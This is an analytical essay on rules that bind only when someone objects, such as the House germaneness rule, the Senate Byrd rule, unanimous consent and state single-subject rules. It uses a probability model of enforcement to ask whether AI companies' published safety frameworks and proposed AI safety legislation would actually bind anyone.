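# Why rules that bind only when someone objects fail, and what this means for AI safety commitments

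## What it means for a rule to bind only when someone objects

Since 1789, the US House of Representatives has required an amendment to concern the same subject as the bill it amends. An amendment that breaks this germaneness rule still goes ahead unless a member objects. *Germaneness of Amendments*, a chapter of the House's procedural manual, *House Practice*, describes the rule as "not self-enforcing" and treats silence as a waiver of the rule for that occasion. The chapter cites a case from October 20, 1971, in which an amendment stayed in place because nobody had challenged its germaneness. Members could then offer further amendments to it on the subject it had introduced.

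When a member does object, the same rule can be very strict. A later edition of House Practice lists amendments that presiding officers have ruled out. Members could not add the enforcement of state firearm laws to a measure on enforcing state liquor laws, or new fuel-buying goals for federal agencies to a bill settling tribal claims. They could not even change the word "livestock" to "agricultural" in a bill on emergency loans to livestock producers, because that would have widened the class of people who could borrow. If no one had objected, the House could have debated and voted on all three amendments.

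An objection-dependent rule is one whose breach ordinarily has no consequence unless someone entitled to object does so. The objector is the person or body that formally challenges the breach, and standing is the right to have the objection heard and decided. In the House, the objection takes the form of a point of order, a member's formal claim that the chamber is breaking a rule, and the presiding officer rules on it. Brown and Fee (1999), in *Points of Order; Parliamentary Inquiries*, note that on rare occasions the presiding officer rules without waiting for a point of order.

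Most American state constitutions contain a similar rule against laws that cover more than one subject. The safety policies that AI companies have published since 2023 may also bind only when someone objects, depending on whether anyone can formally challenge a company that departs from its policy.

### Inspectors, automatic consequences and pledges

A health inspector may visit a restaurant whether or not a customer has complained. Political scientists call this kind of oversight a "police patrol", and oversight that relies on complaints a "fire alarm". The terms come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a paper on how Congress supervises federal agencies. In a police patrol, Congress checks a sample of what agencies do for violations, on its own initiative. With fire alarms, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain about an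 agency, and it steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress does well to prefer alarms, because people hurt by a bad decision tend to find out about it anyway, and Congress avoids patrols that find nothing. Congress may therefore still be overseeing agencies even if it rarely patrols.

This is probably the best general case for leaving enforcement to objectors, but it depends on them raising the alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) summarise the argument as saying that disaffected interests will "invariably" do so. They also point out that researchers knew far less about the next stage, when individual legislators decide whether to intervene. If objectors raise the alarm only some of the time, or legislators ignore it, the legislature saves on patrols but leaves violations uncorrected.

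Fire-alarm oversight also differs from an objection-dependent rule, because a Congress that relies on alarms can still send out a patrol if it becomes suspicious. An objection-dependent rule has no such fallback, so if nobody objects, the matter is settled.

An automatic trigger is a provision under which a stated event brings a stated consequence without anyone having to inspect or object. For example, when the fiscal year ends, a US agency loses the authority to make new commitments from most annual appropriations.

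A pledge that nobody can enforce, such as a campaign promise, differs from an objection-dependent rule because nobody has standing to object when it is broken. The two look similar because voters can complain about a broken promise and vote the politician out. But no court or chair has to hear the complaint and decide whether the politician broke the promise.

### Four conditions for an objection to work

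Someone has to see a breach before they can object to it. This is easy in the House, where a clerk reads an amendment aloud before debate and the members are there to listen. A breach inside a company, such as staff cutting a safety test short, may leave no trace that an outsider could find.

Someone who sees the breach must also have standing. Any member of the House can raise a point of order about germaneness, while a reporter in the gallery who knows the precedents by heart cannot. Standing can also run out. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Amending Process in the House of Representatives*, explains that a member must generally object before debate on the amendment begins. After that the right to object lapses. (Lapse is the loss of the right to challenge a breach because time has run out or a later act has cured it.)

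That person must then be willing to object. Members of the House have at times been very willing. Brown and Fee cite an estimate by Clarence Cannon, a parliamentary clerk who later became a member, that arguments over points of order took up a third of the House's time in the early 20th century. These arguments took up less time by the 1990s. Members may have broken fewer rules, the House may have waived more of them in advance, or more members may have let breaches pass. We can't tell which from the estimate.

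Last, the ruling has to change the outcome. When the chair upholds a germaneness objection, the ruling usually blocks the amendment only in its present form and at that place in the bill, so its sponsor may be able to rewrite it or offer it elsewhere. Sometimes the ruling doesn't even prevent a vote. According to House Practice, on April 12, 1951, the Committee of the Whole (the form in which the House meets to work through amendments) agreed by unanimous consent to vote on an amendment that the chair had already ruled out of order.

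The chance that a breach has a consequence is the product of four probabilities, each of them conditional on the steps before it:

P(consequence | breach) = P(someone sees it) × P(someone who sees it has standing) × P(that person objects) × P(the ruling changes the outcome)

The formula conditions each step on the ones before it, so the four steps need not be independent. Suppose that someone sees half of all breaches, and that in half of those cases someone who sees the breach has standing. Suppose also that such a person objects 40% of the time and that 60% of objections change the outcome. Then the chance of a consequence is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.06. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Although each probability is at least 40%, 94% of breaches would have no consequence. Even if each probability were 0.9, about a third of breaches would have none.

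The formula also helps in judging proposed repairs. In the example, making every breach visible would double the chance of a consequence to 0.12, if the other three numbers stayed the same. Making every eligible person willing to object would raise it to 0.15. If nobody has standing, that factor is zero, so the chance of a consequence is zero however visible the breach is. A company could publish every detail of its safety testing and still have nobody with standing to object.

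The third factor depends on how many people could object. The House has 435 members. If each had a 1% chance of objecting to a given amendment, and they all decided independently, the chance of at least one objection would be 1 − 0.99^435, or almost 99%. This is why giving many people standing to object is attractive. But legislators do not decide independently, and when party leaders agree to let an amendment through, most of the members who might have objected stay quiet. Having many possible objectors protects a rule only to the extent that they have different reasons to speak or keep quiet.

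### Two hard cases

A legislature might go twenty years without a germaneness objection because members expect that any unrelated amendment would draw one, and so never offer any. The rule is still objection-dependent, since the definition concerns what would follow from a breach, not how often breaches occur. It is also working about as well as any rule can. But a dead rule, which members break every week without anyone objecting, would leave the same record of no objections, so someone has to count the breaches to tell the two apart.

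Whether fear of an objection deters a rule-breaker depends partly on what they stand to lose. Suppose a breach brings a gain G if it goes through and a loss L if an objection succeeds, and the chance of that loss is p. The breach is a bad bet only if pL is greater than (1 − p)G. With p at 0.06, the loss would have to be nearly sixteen times the gain. In the House the loss is typically small. A member whose amendment is ruled out on a point of order ends up roughly where they would have been without offering it, minus some effort and perhaps some embarrassment. Where the only penalty is that the breach gets undone, fear of an objection will deter people only if an objection is close to certain or if failing in public would hurt them.

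The other hard case is a rule whose only possible objector is the party it binds. A company might promise to delay a product until it passes a test, but let only its own chief executive decide whether the promise has been broken. This fits the definition, because someone is entitled to object. But the chief executive will almost never be willing to object to a deliberate breach, so the rule is hard to distinguish from a pledge.

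Some rules that an organisation enforces against itself can work, though. The House wrote the germaneness rule, is bound by it, and has one of its own officers decide disputes. The rule can still constrain the House because a single member may object without the majority's permission, although the majority can waive the rule beforehand for a particular bill. The test of a self-imposed rule is therefore whether a person or body inside the organisation can force a decision against the wishes of whoever broke it. A board committee with its own powers might qualify, but an adviser whom the chief executive can overrule or dismiss probably would not.

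### Single-subject rules and AI safety frameworks

A single-subject rule, usually found in a state constitution, limits each law or ballot measure to one subject. *The Single-Subject Rule* (Briffault 2019) counts some version of it in 43 state constitutions. New Jersey adopted the first general one in 1844, and every state that has joined the Union since has one. Ohio's is typical: "No bill shall contain more than one subject". The drafters wanted to prevent logrolling and riders. In logrolling, legislators combine several proposals that each lack a majority, so that the minorities behind them add up to a majority. A rider is a provision that could not pass alone, so its backers attach it to a popular bill. The House germaneness rule prevents only some of this because it applies to amendments, and members can still introduce a bill that covers many subjects from the start. A single-subject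 rule applies to the finished law. The objector is usually someone who sues, and a court decides.

A short list of violations is hard to interpret. A Maryland court noted in 1990 that the state had found two in 139 years, and a Minnesota court in 2005 counted five in 148 years. Such low counts could mean that legislatures obey the rule, that opponents never sue, or that judges forgive almost anything. Briffault's survey suggests that the judges are the main reason. Objectors do come forward, and one study he cites found the rule at stake in 102 cases in 2016 alone. But over the past century and a half, state courts have rejected most challenges to state legislation, partly because no court has found a reliable test for what counts as one subject. Almost any law could be split into several bills, and almost any two topics fall under a common heading if the heading is broad enough. The weak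 factor in the formula here is often the last one, the chance that the objection changes the outcome.

An AI safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, such as giving significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to build a biological weapon. It describes how the company will test for that ability and what protections it will add if a model comes close to having it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, traces the history of these frameworks. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI,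 Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

METR found conditions for halting the deployment of a model in nine of the twelve policies, and conditions for halting its development in eight. All twelve state an intention to have some internal or external oversight of whether the company follows the policy, and all provide for the company to update it over time. A company that writes, interprets and can revise its own policy is close to the second hard case. How close depends on whether the planned oversight gives anyone the power to force a decision.

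Legislators have begun to make AI developers' safety policies legally binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. A company that departs from its own policy then also breaks the law, and someone outside the company may have standing to act on the breach.

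## Waiver in Congress: how the germaneness rule is set aside

The germaneness rule of 1789, now clause 7 of House Rule XVI, bars an amendment on a "subject different from that under consideration". The House amended the rule in 1822 and has kept it in every Congress since. The British Parliament did not require amendments to be relevant until 1883. House Practice explains that without such a rule, members can use an amendment to replace an entire bill with something unrelated, and their colleagues may have to vote on a proposal that they had no reason to expect and have not prepared for.

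### A point of order from start to finish

After the clerk has read an amendment, a member who wants to challenge it must act before its sponsor begins to speak. The member can make the point of order at once or reserve it, which keeps the right to object while some of the debate takes place. Reserving needs the chair's permission, and the chair can require the member to decide whether to object before debate continues. A member who was already standing and asking to be heard when debate began may still object. Everyone else loses the right and, according to House Practice, does not regain it even if the House agrees to have the clerk read the amendment again.

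The objector ordinarily states why the amendment is not germane, and the sponsor answers. The chair may also hear other members, but nobody may argue about whether the amendment is a good idea. The sponsor has the burden of proving that the amendment is germane. If it is germane under only one of two plausible readings, the sponsor must show that the germane reading is correct, or the chair may rule the amendment out of order.

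To rule on whether an amendment is germane, the chair compares it with the text of the bill as it stands at that moment. The sponsor's apparent motives don't count, and the bill's title is at most a clue. A related subject is not enough. For example, a limit on orange imports is not germane to a bill that supports the price of domestic oranges, because a different committee handles imports. If any part of an amendment is not germane, the whole amendment is treated as not germane. Members can appeal the chair's ruling.

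The chair judges germaneness against the bill as amended so far, so each adopted amendment can change what is germane next. In August 1978 the House was considering a bill on military aid to foreign countries, which an earlier amendment had broadened to cover economic relations with them. The chair ruled that an amendment lifting sanctions on Rhodesia was germane to the broadened bill. A member who lets an unrelated amendment through without objecting may therefore also lose later objections.

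### Waiver before the debate starts

The House can waive the germaneness rule by vote as well as by silence on the floor. For most major bills, the Rules Committee, which the majority party controls, writes a resolution, called a special rule, that sets the terms of debate. The House adopts it by majority vote. A special rule can waive points of order against a particular amendment, and then no member can challenge that amendment as non-germane, even one who wants to.

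A member who says nothing still has standing to object, and either chooses not to use it or forgets to. A special rule that waives the germaneness rule for an amendment takes that standing away from all 435 members. The second factor in the formula for the chance that a breach has a consequence therefore drops to zero.

The waiver also applies if the House changes a protected amendment during debate, so members cannot object that the new version goes beyond what the waiver covered. The committee can leave one part of an amendment open to challenge and protect the rest.

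A special rule can even adopt the amendment itself, through a "self-executing" provision that adds the amendment to the bill when the House votes to adopt the rule. House Practice explains that a germaneness objection is then impossible because the amendment never comes before the House separately. Members who want to debate the bill but dislike the amendment must decide both questions with one vote.

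The manual says that the House "frequently" waives germaneness by special rule, but it gives no count. A count of waivers would overstate the number of breaches, since the Rules Committee often waives points of order as a precaution, including against amendments that may well be germane. The practice does show that a House majority can set the rule aside whenever it has the votes to pass a special rule, and it usually has them.

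### Objections that lead to a majority vote

The House has tried several times to give objectors something back without taking the final decision away from the majority.

Until 1972, House members could not object that a Senate amendment to a House bill was not germane. Since then, they have been able to raise a point of order against Senate material in a conference report, the compromise text negotiated by the two chambers, if that material would not have been germane in the House. Chairs have upheld such objections to, for instance, unemployment benefits that the Senate added to a bill on import duties for ship equipment. But upholding an objection only allows a member to move to reject the material, and the House votes on that motion after 40 minutes of debate. If the motion passes, the whole conference report is rejected, and the House considers a version without that material. Members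 who want the rest of the compromise therefore have a reason to accept the nongermane part.

A newer House procedure lets any member challenge a special rule that contains a waiver allowing a non-germane amendment to be considered. The House renewed this procedure on January 3, 2025, as part of its rules for the 119th Congress. It did so through a separate order, which has the force of a House rule for a limited period, usually one Congress, but is not part of the standing rules. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Floor Proceedings in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025) describes the steps. A member raises a point of order against the special rule, but the chair does not rule on it. Instead, the House debates for 20 minutes, split equally between the objector and an opponent, and then votes on whether to consider the special rule despite the waiver. If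 the House votes no, it cannot take up the special rule. The only change from the previous Congress's order was to allow one motion to adjourn before the vote.

This makes the waiver more visible and gives the objector ten minutes to explain what is wrong with it. The procedure probably changes few outcomes, because the members who vote on whether to consider the special rule also vote on whether to adopt it, and a majority that can win the second vote can normally win the first. It also depends on an objector, since there is no debate on the waiver and no separate vote if nobody raises the point of order.

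Congress had used almost the same device thirty years earlier, in the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995. The Act lets members object to legislation that would impose costs above a set threshold on state, local or tribal governments without paying for them. If a special rule waives this objection in the House, members can raise a point of order against the special rule itself. Again the House debates for 20 minutes and votes on whether to go ahead. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that members had raised at least 13 of these points of order in the House. Only one, raised in 1996 against a proposed minimum wage increase, had led the House to reject a provision.

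One success in 13 is a poor record, though it doesn't count any mandates that sponsors rewrote or dropped to avoid an objection. Some objectors may also have wanted the debate more than the vote, since a member who is certain to lose still gets ten minutes to attack the bill. But the procedure did little to make Congress keep its own rule once a majority had decided to proceed.

### The Byrd rule

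The Senate seems an even less likely place to find a rule that is reliably enforced. It has no general germaneness rule, only narrower ones for situations such as amendments to appropriations bills and amendments offered after senators have voted to limit debate. Its rules also depend on someone objecting. The Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Points of Order in the Senate* (2025) notes that the presiding officer generally doesn't enforce them unprompted. A senator has to raise a point of order, and the presiding officer then usually rules on the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan expert on procedure.

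Senators sometimes decide procedural questions themselves, without a ruling from the presiding officer. The Congressional Research Service explains that a question no rule or precedent covers may go straight to them, and that they also decide whether a legislative amendment to an appropriations bill is germane. The senators who vote on germaneness may well want the amendment to pass.

The Byrd rule has a much stronger record. It applies to reconciliation bills, which are budget bills that the Senate handles under special procedures. Opponents can hold up most Senate bills until 60 senators vote to end debate, but debate on a reconciliation bill ends after 20 hours, so a simple majority can pass it. The majority party may therefore be tempted to use reconciliation to pass other things too. The Byrd rule, section 313 of the Congressional Budget Act, bars provisions that are extraneous to the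 bill's purpose. Under one of its six tests, a provision is extraneous if it changes neither spending nor revenue.

Any senator may object to a provision under the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* describes a successful objection as "surgical", because it removes the offending provision and leaves the rest of the bill before the Senate. The rule applies at every stage of a bill's passage. If an objection to a conference report succeeds, the Senate strikes the material, considers a substitute without it and, if it adopts the substitute, sends the measure back to the House (Gorman, 2025). Setting the rule aside takes 60 votes, and a party with 60 votes would have less need of reconciliation.

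The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* counts senators' actions under the rule on 23 reconciliation measures, from late 1985 to the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Senators took action under the rule on 19 of these measures. They raised 83 points of order, of which 73 (88%) succeeded in whole or in part. They also made 69 motions to waive the rule, and the Senate rejected 60.

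Senators choose which objections to raise and tend to pick ones they expect to win, and nobody knows how many extraneous provisions passed unchallenged, so these figures don't show that the rule catches 88% of breaches. The waiver votes are more informative, because in each case somebody wanted the provision enough to ask the Senate to set the rule aside, and the Senate refused 87% of the time.

Much of the rule's effect comes before a bill reaches the floor. The parliamentarian reviews drafts, hears arguments from both parties, and then advises which provisions would break the rule. In the House, by contrast, the presiding officer ordinarily refuses to say whether an amendment would be germane until someone offers it. Early advice lets sponsors fix a provision instead of losing it, so counts of floor objections miss many of the rule's effects.

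### The 2025 reconciliation law

President Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill was a hard test of the rule, because the Senate's Republican majority wanted to pass a long list of policies with few or no Democratic votes. The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, found that dozens of provisions broke the rule, as the Washington Examiner's *Byrd droppings* reported. Their subjects ranged from space shuttles to contracts for electric vehicles, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP's 'Big' Bill Gets Smaller as Senate Parliamentarian Rules* (2025). Republicans did not give up on all of them, and one of the party's Senate leaders said they could rewrite a provision and "dial it a little differently". The rule thus removed some policies and changed the wording of others, and a rewritten provision might still achieve much of the original's purpose.

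The screening also depended on objectors. Democratic senators took challenges to the parliamentarian, and when Republicans rewrote sections of the bill, Democrats checked the changes for new breaches. They had strong reasons to look, because they opposed the bill and had few other ways to change it.

The Byrd rule gave Democrats little help in disputing how Republicans measured the cost of the tax cuts. In the Senate Budget Committee's *More Provisions Violate Byrd Rule in Republicans One Big Beautiful Bill*, the committee's Democrats objected to the Republicans' proposed "current policy" baseline, which assumes that expiring tax cuts will continue, so that extending them appears to cost little or nothing. The Democrats called this an unprecedented abuse of the budget law and noted that the parliamentarian had not resolved the question. Republicans went ahead with their baseline. Although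 they could not have found 60 votes to waive the Byrd rule, they could choose the figures used to test whether the bill complied with it. Whenever a rule relies on a measurement, the people it binds can avoid it in the same way if they control the measurement.

By the bill's final votes, the remaining objections could be nearly symbolic. On July 1, 2025, the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, raised a Byrd rule point of order against the bill's title, the "One Big Beautiful Bill Act". The point of order succeeded, and the title was removed.

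The best-known deletion that night was a provision to stop states from regulating artificial intelligence. Large technology companies and White House advisers had supported it, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). They were voting on whether they wanted the provision, not on whether it broke the Byrd rule, so the removal of a provision from a reconciliation bill is not in itself evidence that the rule worked.

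### Why the Byrd rule holds better

The germaneness rule and the Byrd rule both aim to keep unrelated material out of a bill, and both depend on a member to object. Any member of the chamber can do so unless the rule has been waived. The clearest difference is who has to agree to a waiver. In the House, the majority that wants the amendment can waive the germaneness rule by itself. In the Senate, waiving the Byrd rule usually requires the consent of some of the people the rule protects. In 2025, for example, Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so they would have needed at least seven votes from outside their party.

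Like the Byrd rule, the unfunded mandates procedure guarantees the objector a hearing and prevents a silent waiver. But it leaves the decision to a simple majority in the House, and by 2004 it had stopped one provision. So a guaranteed hearing does not seem to be enough. The comparison is rough, since the rules cover different subjects in different chambers, but the gap between one success in 13 under the mandates procedure and 73 in 83 under the Byrd rule is very wide.

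The consequences of a successful objection matter too. A senator can have a single provision removed without endangering the rest of the bill, so it is easier to object to part of a bill one broadly supports. A House member who gets Senate material rejected from a conference report brings down a compromise that may have taken months to negotiate.

The Byrd rule also protects the bargain that makes reconciliation possible. The Senate minority loses its power to delay a budget bill, and in return the majority accepts limits on what the bill can contain. A majority that ignored those limits would help create a precedent that the other party could use later. The germaneness rule protects no such bargain, since a House majority can already pass almost anything it agrees on, as a separate bill if necessary.

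The Byrd rule's weak point is that the parliamentarian only advises. The presiding officer could disregard the advice and reject a valid objection. Overturning that ruling on appeal would take 60 votes, so the threshold that normally protects the minority would make the breach hard to reverse. The main safeguard is custom, along with each party's fear of what the other would do with the same power.

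### The case for letting silence count

The House may still be right to waive the germaneness rule. The rule exists largely to prevent surprise. If members have read an amendment, know that it is off the subject and are content to vote on it anyway, their silence is real consent and enforcing the rule would not protect them from anything.

Enforcing the rule only when a member objects also saves time. Clarence Cannon estimated that arguments over points of order once took up a third of the House's time, which suggests how long enforcement can take when members insist on their rules. A chair who had to check every amendment would spend much of the day on questions that no member wanted answered.

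Waiving the rule in advance can also be defended. The House votes on special rules in public, so voters can hold members responsible for them, which is harder with an amendment that passed because nobody was listening. A waiver can also let members combine two policies in a deal when neither side would accept the parts separately. Critics would call this logrolling, which the single-subject rules in state constitutions aim to prevent. But some good legislation passes this way, and a legislature that could never link issues could not reach many compromises.

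Since 1822, the House has been able to suspend its rules by a two-thirds vote, a procedure it uses for broadly supported bills. In the current Congress, the Speaker can normally allow such votes only on Mondays, Tuesdays and Wednesdays. Suspension fits the idea of consent better than a special rule does, because a two-thirds majority usually includes some members of the minority party.

Silence is good evidence of consent if the people who stayed quiet knew about the breach, could have objected with little effort or risk, and had something to lose from the breach. The last condition limits the argument most. House members can reasonably waive a rule that protects them from surprise. But under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, the rules protect states, cities and tribes, while only members of Congress can object. Silence in the House is very weak evidence that a city that will have to pay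 for a mandate agrees to it. The same problem arises with any safety rule that protects the public but relies on insiders to object.

### Unanimous consent, where one objection is enough

The Senate also treats silence as consent so that it can act quickly. A senator asks for unanimous consent to take a step, such as passing a bill without debate or a recorded vote, and if nobody objects, the Senate takes it. A single objection blocks the request. No one has to rule on whether the objection is valid, and the majority cannot outvote it. The Senate can also create a germaneness requirement this way, by agreeing unanimously to bar unrelated amendments to a particular bill.

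Any one of the 100 senators can block a request for unanimous consent, so even a small chance of objection from each can make failure likely. If each senator had a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance of at least one objection would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If each had a 5% chance, it would be more than 99%. Unanimous consent therefore works best for business that hardly any senator opposes, and a request on a disputed bill will probably fail.

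Two AI safety bills failed this way in September 2026. In the middle of the month, the Republican senator John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance the AI Emergency Button Act, and the Senate blocked it (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). On September 29, the Democratic senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would require safety reviews of advanced AI models, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

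Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of the most advanced models would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to adopt safety plans and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

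Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, and that was enough to stop the request. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz argued the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he preferred a role for independent judges. He also wanted any federal standards to address the growing patchwork of state AI laws, and warned against legislating hastily or behind closed doors. He said he was working on a bill about catastrophic AI risks with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Warner described his request as pared down as far as possible, and said every member he had spoken to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act.

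The objection can fairly be defended on procedural grounds. The bill was so new that it did not yet have a number, and it would have set up a regulator for a whole industry. That is a lot to pass without a recorded vote just because no one objected. Cruz's objection also did not defeat the bill, since its supporters could still bring it up through committee and debate. But it did delay the bill, and Warner expected Congress to be away until after the elections on November 3.

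A single objection can be so powerful in Congress because it protects whatever is already in place. A successful germaneness objection in the House keeps a bill on its original subject, and a senator who refuses unanimous consent leaves the law as it is. In this case, the refusal meant there would be no AI Safety Board for the time being. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for some of the largest stock market listings in history could be trusted to regulate themselves.

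## Lapse in the states: single-subject violations that nobody challenges in time

In Congress, only members can object to unrelated material in a bill, and only before it passes. The single-subject rules in state constitutions let outsiders object as well. A company that loses business under a new law, or a defendant charged under it, can ask a court to strike the law down months or years after the vote. Legislators cannot waive these rules, even unanimously. The state rules therefore avoid the main weakness of the House germaneness rule, but the right to object can still lapse, in some states before the law has harmed anyone who would have reason to sue.

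### What the rule was meant to stop

In 1870 the Michigan Supreme Court struck down an act that paid for improvements to three state roads. Chief Justice Thomas Cooley wrote that putting the roads in one bill invited the supporters of each to combine, "when, perhaps, neither could be passed separately". Briffault treats the decision as a classic statement of the case against logrolling. He also quotes a 1987 article by the legal scholar Robert Williams listing other abuses that angered voters in the early 19th century, such as last-minute votes on important bills and laws passed in haste with hardly anyone watching.

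The single-subject rule may originally have had a narrower target than modern courts assume. *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative* (Marshfield 2026) examines all 63 known debates about the rule at state constitutional conventions, starting in 1837. In that period, legislatures spent much of their time on laws for particular people and places, such as divorces, company charters and grants to single towns. Delegates in Indiana estimated in 1850 that more than 66% of the state's laws were of this kind. Legislators traded votes to pass them, and Marshfield blames the resulting spending for the debt defaults of a third of the states in the 1830s and 1840s.

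Marshfield finds a second purpose in the debates, which was to make the law easier to find as statutes piled up without a catalogue. Evans and Bannister, in *Reanimating the States' Single Subject Jurisprudence*, saw no evidence of this purpose in Indiana's debates, so it may have mattered only in some states.

Forty-three states now have some version of the single-subject rule, but four apply it only to certain bills. Arkansas and Mississippi limit it to appropriations bills, and New York and Wisconsin limit it to private or local bills (Tyler 2024, *Lost in Translation*).

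### From enactment to remedy

A recent Iowa case shows how long a challenge can take. In 2020 the state's legislature gave existing electricity transmission companies a right of first refusal over new projects, so they did not have to compete for them. The proposal had repeatedly failed as a separate bill. It passed in the final hours of the session as part of a fifty-page appropriations bill, according to the Iowa Supreme Court's *LS Power Midcontinent, LLC v. State*.

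Companies that wanted to bid for the work sued, and the trial court ruled that they lacked standing. The Iowa Supreme Court sent the case back in March 2023 and sharply criticized logrolling, as Laird (2023) reports in *Iowa Supreme Court sends case on "protectionist" legislation back to trial court*. The trial court declared the provision unconstitutional in 2024. By then the existing companies had received projects without competition, and the parties returned to the Iowa Supreme Court to argue over whether work on those projects could go ahead. The Iowa Legislature's summary of the 2025 ruling explains that a law passed in breach of the rule is void from the beginning. A court can soften the consequences for people who reasonably relied on the law in good faith.

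An objector with standing still starts at a disadvantage because courts presume that a law is valid. In *City of St. Louis v. State* (2024), the Missouri Supreme Court repeated an older statement that attacks on legislation for procedural faults "are not favored". Dragich (2001) found in *State Constitutional Restrictions on Legislative Procedure* that some courts ask for proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and that one in Ohio spoke of a "manifestly gross and fraudulent" violation.

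The court then usually asks whether the parts of the law are germane to each other or to some common subject. Judges can apply this test loosely. Missouri's Supreme Court once upheld a law that combined funding for emergency medical services with a ban on a type of development finance in flood plains, on the theory that less building there would mean fewer emergencies.

If the court does find a violation, it can remove the unrelated part and keep the rest, or it can strike down the whole law. In 1999 the Illinois Supreme Court struck down an entire anti-crime law, the Safe Neighborhoods Law, which had been in force for almost five years. The court objected to provisions on a nutrition programme for mothers and young children and on the licensing of youth care facilities, but its ruling also voided the gunrunning charge against the defendant who had challenged the law. According to a press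 report that Dragich cites, more than 2,600 weapons convictions were affected.

Litigants keep bringing these challenges despite the poor odds. Dragich suggests that the challenges are cheap, because a lawyer needs little more than the text of the law, and that they give those who lost in the legislature a last chance to defeat the law.

### How codification can cure a violation

Legislatures pass separate acts, called session laws, and periodically gather the ones still in force into an organised code. In Florida, adopting a law into the code makes a single-subject violation largely immune from challenge. Tyler explains that courts there will hear a challenge only to how the law applied during the window period, which runs from the date it took effect to the date the legislature adopted it as part of the Florida Statutes. This period now lasts a year or less, but it could last about two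 years when Florida adopted its code every other year.

The length of Leo Salters's prison sentence depended on exact dates. On April 27, 1997, he took eight bottles of Pepto-Bismol from a supermarket, and a jury convicted him of strong-arm robbery. The state's sentencing guidelines called for 27 to 45 months, but a 1995 law on violent career criminals allowed much more, and the judge gave him 35 years, with a minimum of 30.

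An appeals court upheld Salters's sentence under a 1995 Florida law because it thought the window for challenging the law had closed on October 1, 1996. The Florida Supreme Court later held, in another defendant's case, that the law had violated the single-subject rule. In *Salters v. State* (2000), it put the closing date at May 24, 1997, when the legislature adopted its new code. Salters had committed his offence 27 days before that, so he won a new sentencing. Venero challenged the same law over offences he committed on October 31, 1997, and the court held that he had no standing.

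A related dispute concerned the legislature's 1995 changes to the sentencing guidelines. In *Heggs v. State*, the Florida Supreme Court agreed that this window also opened on October 1, 1995. It did not need to decide when the window closed, because Heggs had standing on either of the two competing dates. It took up that question later, in *Trapp v. State*. The court refused relief even to people inside the window if they could have received the same sentence under the previous guidelines.

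A legislature can also deliberately end the period for challenges by re-enacting the law. In January 2002 a Florida appeals court found that a 1999 "three strikes" law violated the single-subject rule, and that it could still be challenged because the legislature had not yet re-enacted that year's statutes. According to an analysis for the Florida House of Representatives (2002), a pending bill to re-enact the law would end the challenge period.

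Re-enactment sometimes corrects the original fault. After a trial court ruled against a Florida law that combined workers' compensation with international trade, the legislature split it into two bills and passed each one in 1991. Legislators could then vote for one and against the other, which the rule is supposed to guarantee. They have no such choice when they adopt a code, because they approve a whole body of law at once. In 2006, in a case about a defendant named Rothauser, a Florida appeals court called codification "the ultimate act of logrolling." The state's Supreme Court had already found that the statute Rothauser was charged under violated the rule, but the appeals court upheld the statute because precedent required it to.

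Tyler traces the doctrine to a remark in a 1911 case about a law's title. Many constitutions require a law's title to state its subject, so that people can tell what the law covers. Publishing the law in a well-organised code arguably serves the same purpose, so it makes some sense to say that codification cures a bad title. Florida's courts later extended this reasoning to laws with too many subjects. It works much less well there, because codifying a provision that passed only through a vote trade does not give it any more support.

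Iowa also treats codification as a cure, but it looks at the date of the challenge rather than the date of the offence, which is what matters in Florida. In *State v. Mabry* (1990), the Iowa Supreme Court declined to decide whether a criminal law covered more than one subject, because the law had been in the Iowa Code long before the defendant challenged it. In *Tabor v. State*, the court added that codification bars later challenges only if nobody has challenged the law before the code is complete. In *Iowa Department of Transportation v. Iowa District Court for Linn County*, it confirmed that a successful, timely challenge also helps everyone else whom the defect harms.

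These details change how much depends on a single objector. In Iowa, one person who sues early and wins can protect people who never heard of the case, but if no one sues in time, no one can challenge the violation afterward. In Florida, people affected during the window can still object later, as Salters did, but even a complete victory did not help Rothauser.

In a 1987 act, the Iowa General Assembly re-enacted provisions from earlier bills to remove doubt about their validity. It also declared that whenever it passes an act, it has necessarily found that the act covers one subject. If courts accepted that finding as conclusive, the single-subject rule would be little more than the legislature's promise to follow it.

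The Illinois Supreme Court, by contrast, refused in 1999 to let codification cure a violation. The justices accepted that a cut-off would make new laws more certain, but they did not think that certainty could outweigh an unconstitutional enactment. Tyler wants Florida to follow Illinois. That would help people like Rothauser, although the 2,600 weapons convictions in Illinois show how disruptive a late ruling can be.

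### Deadlines and signed bills

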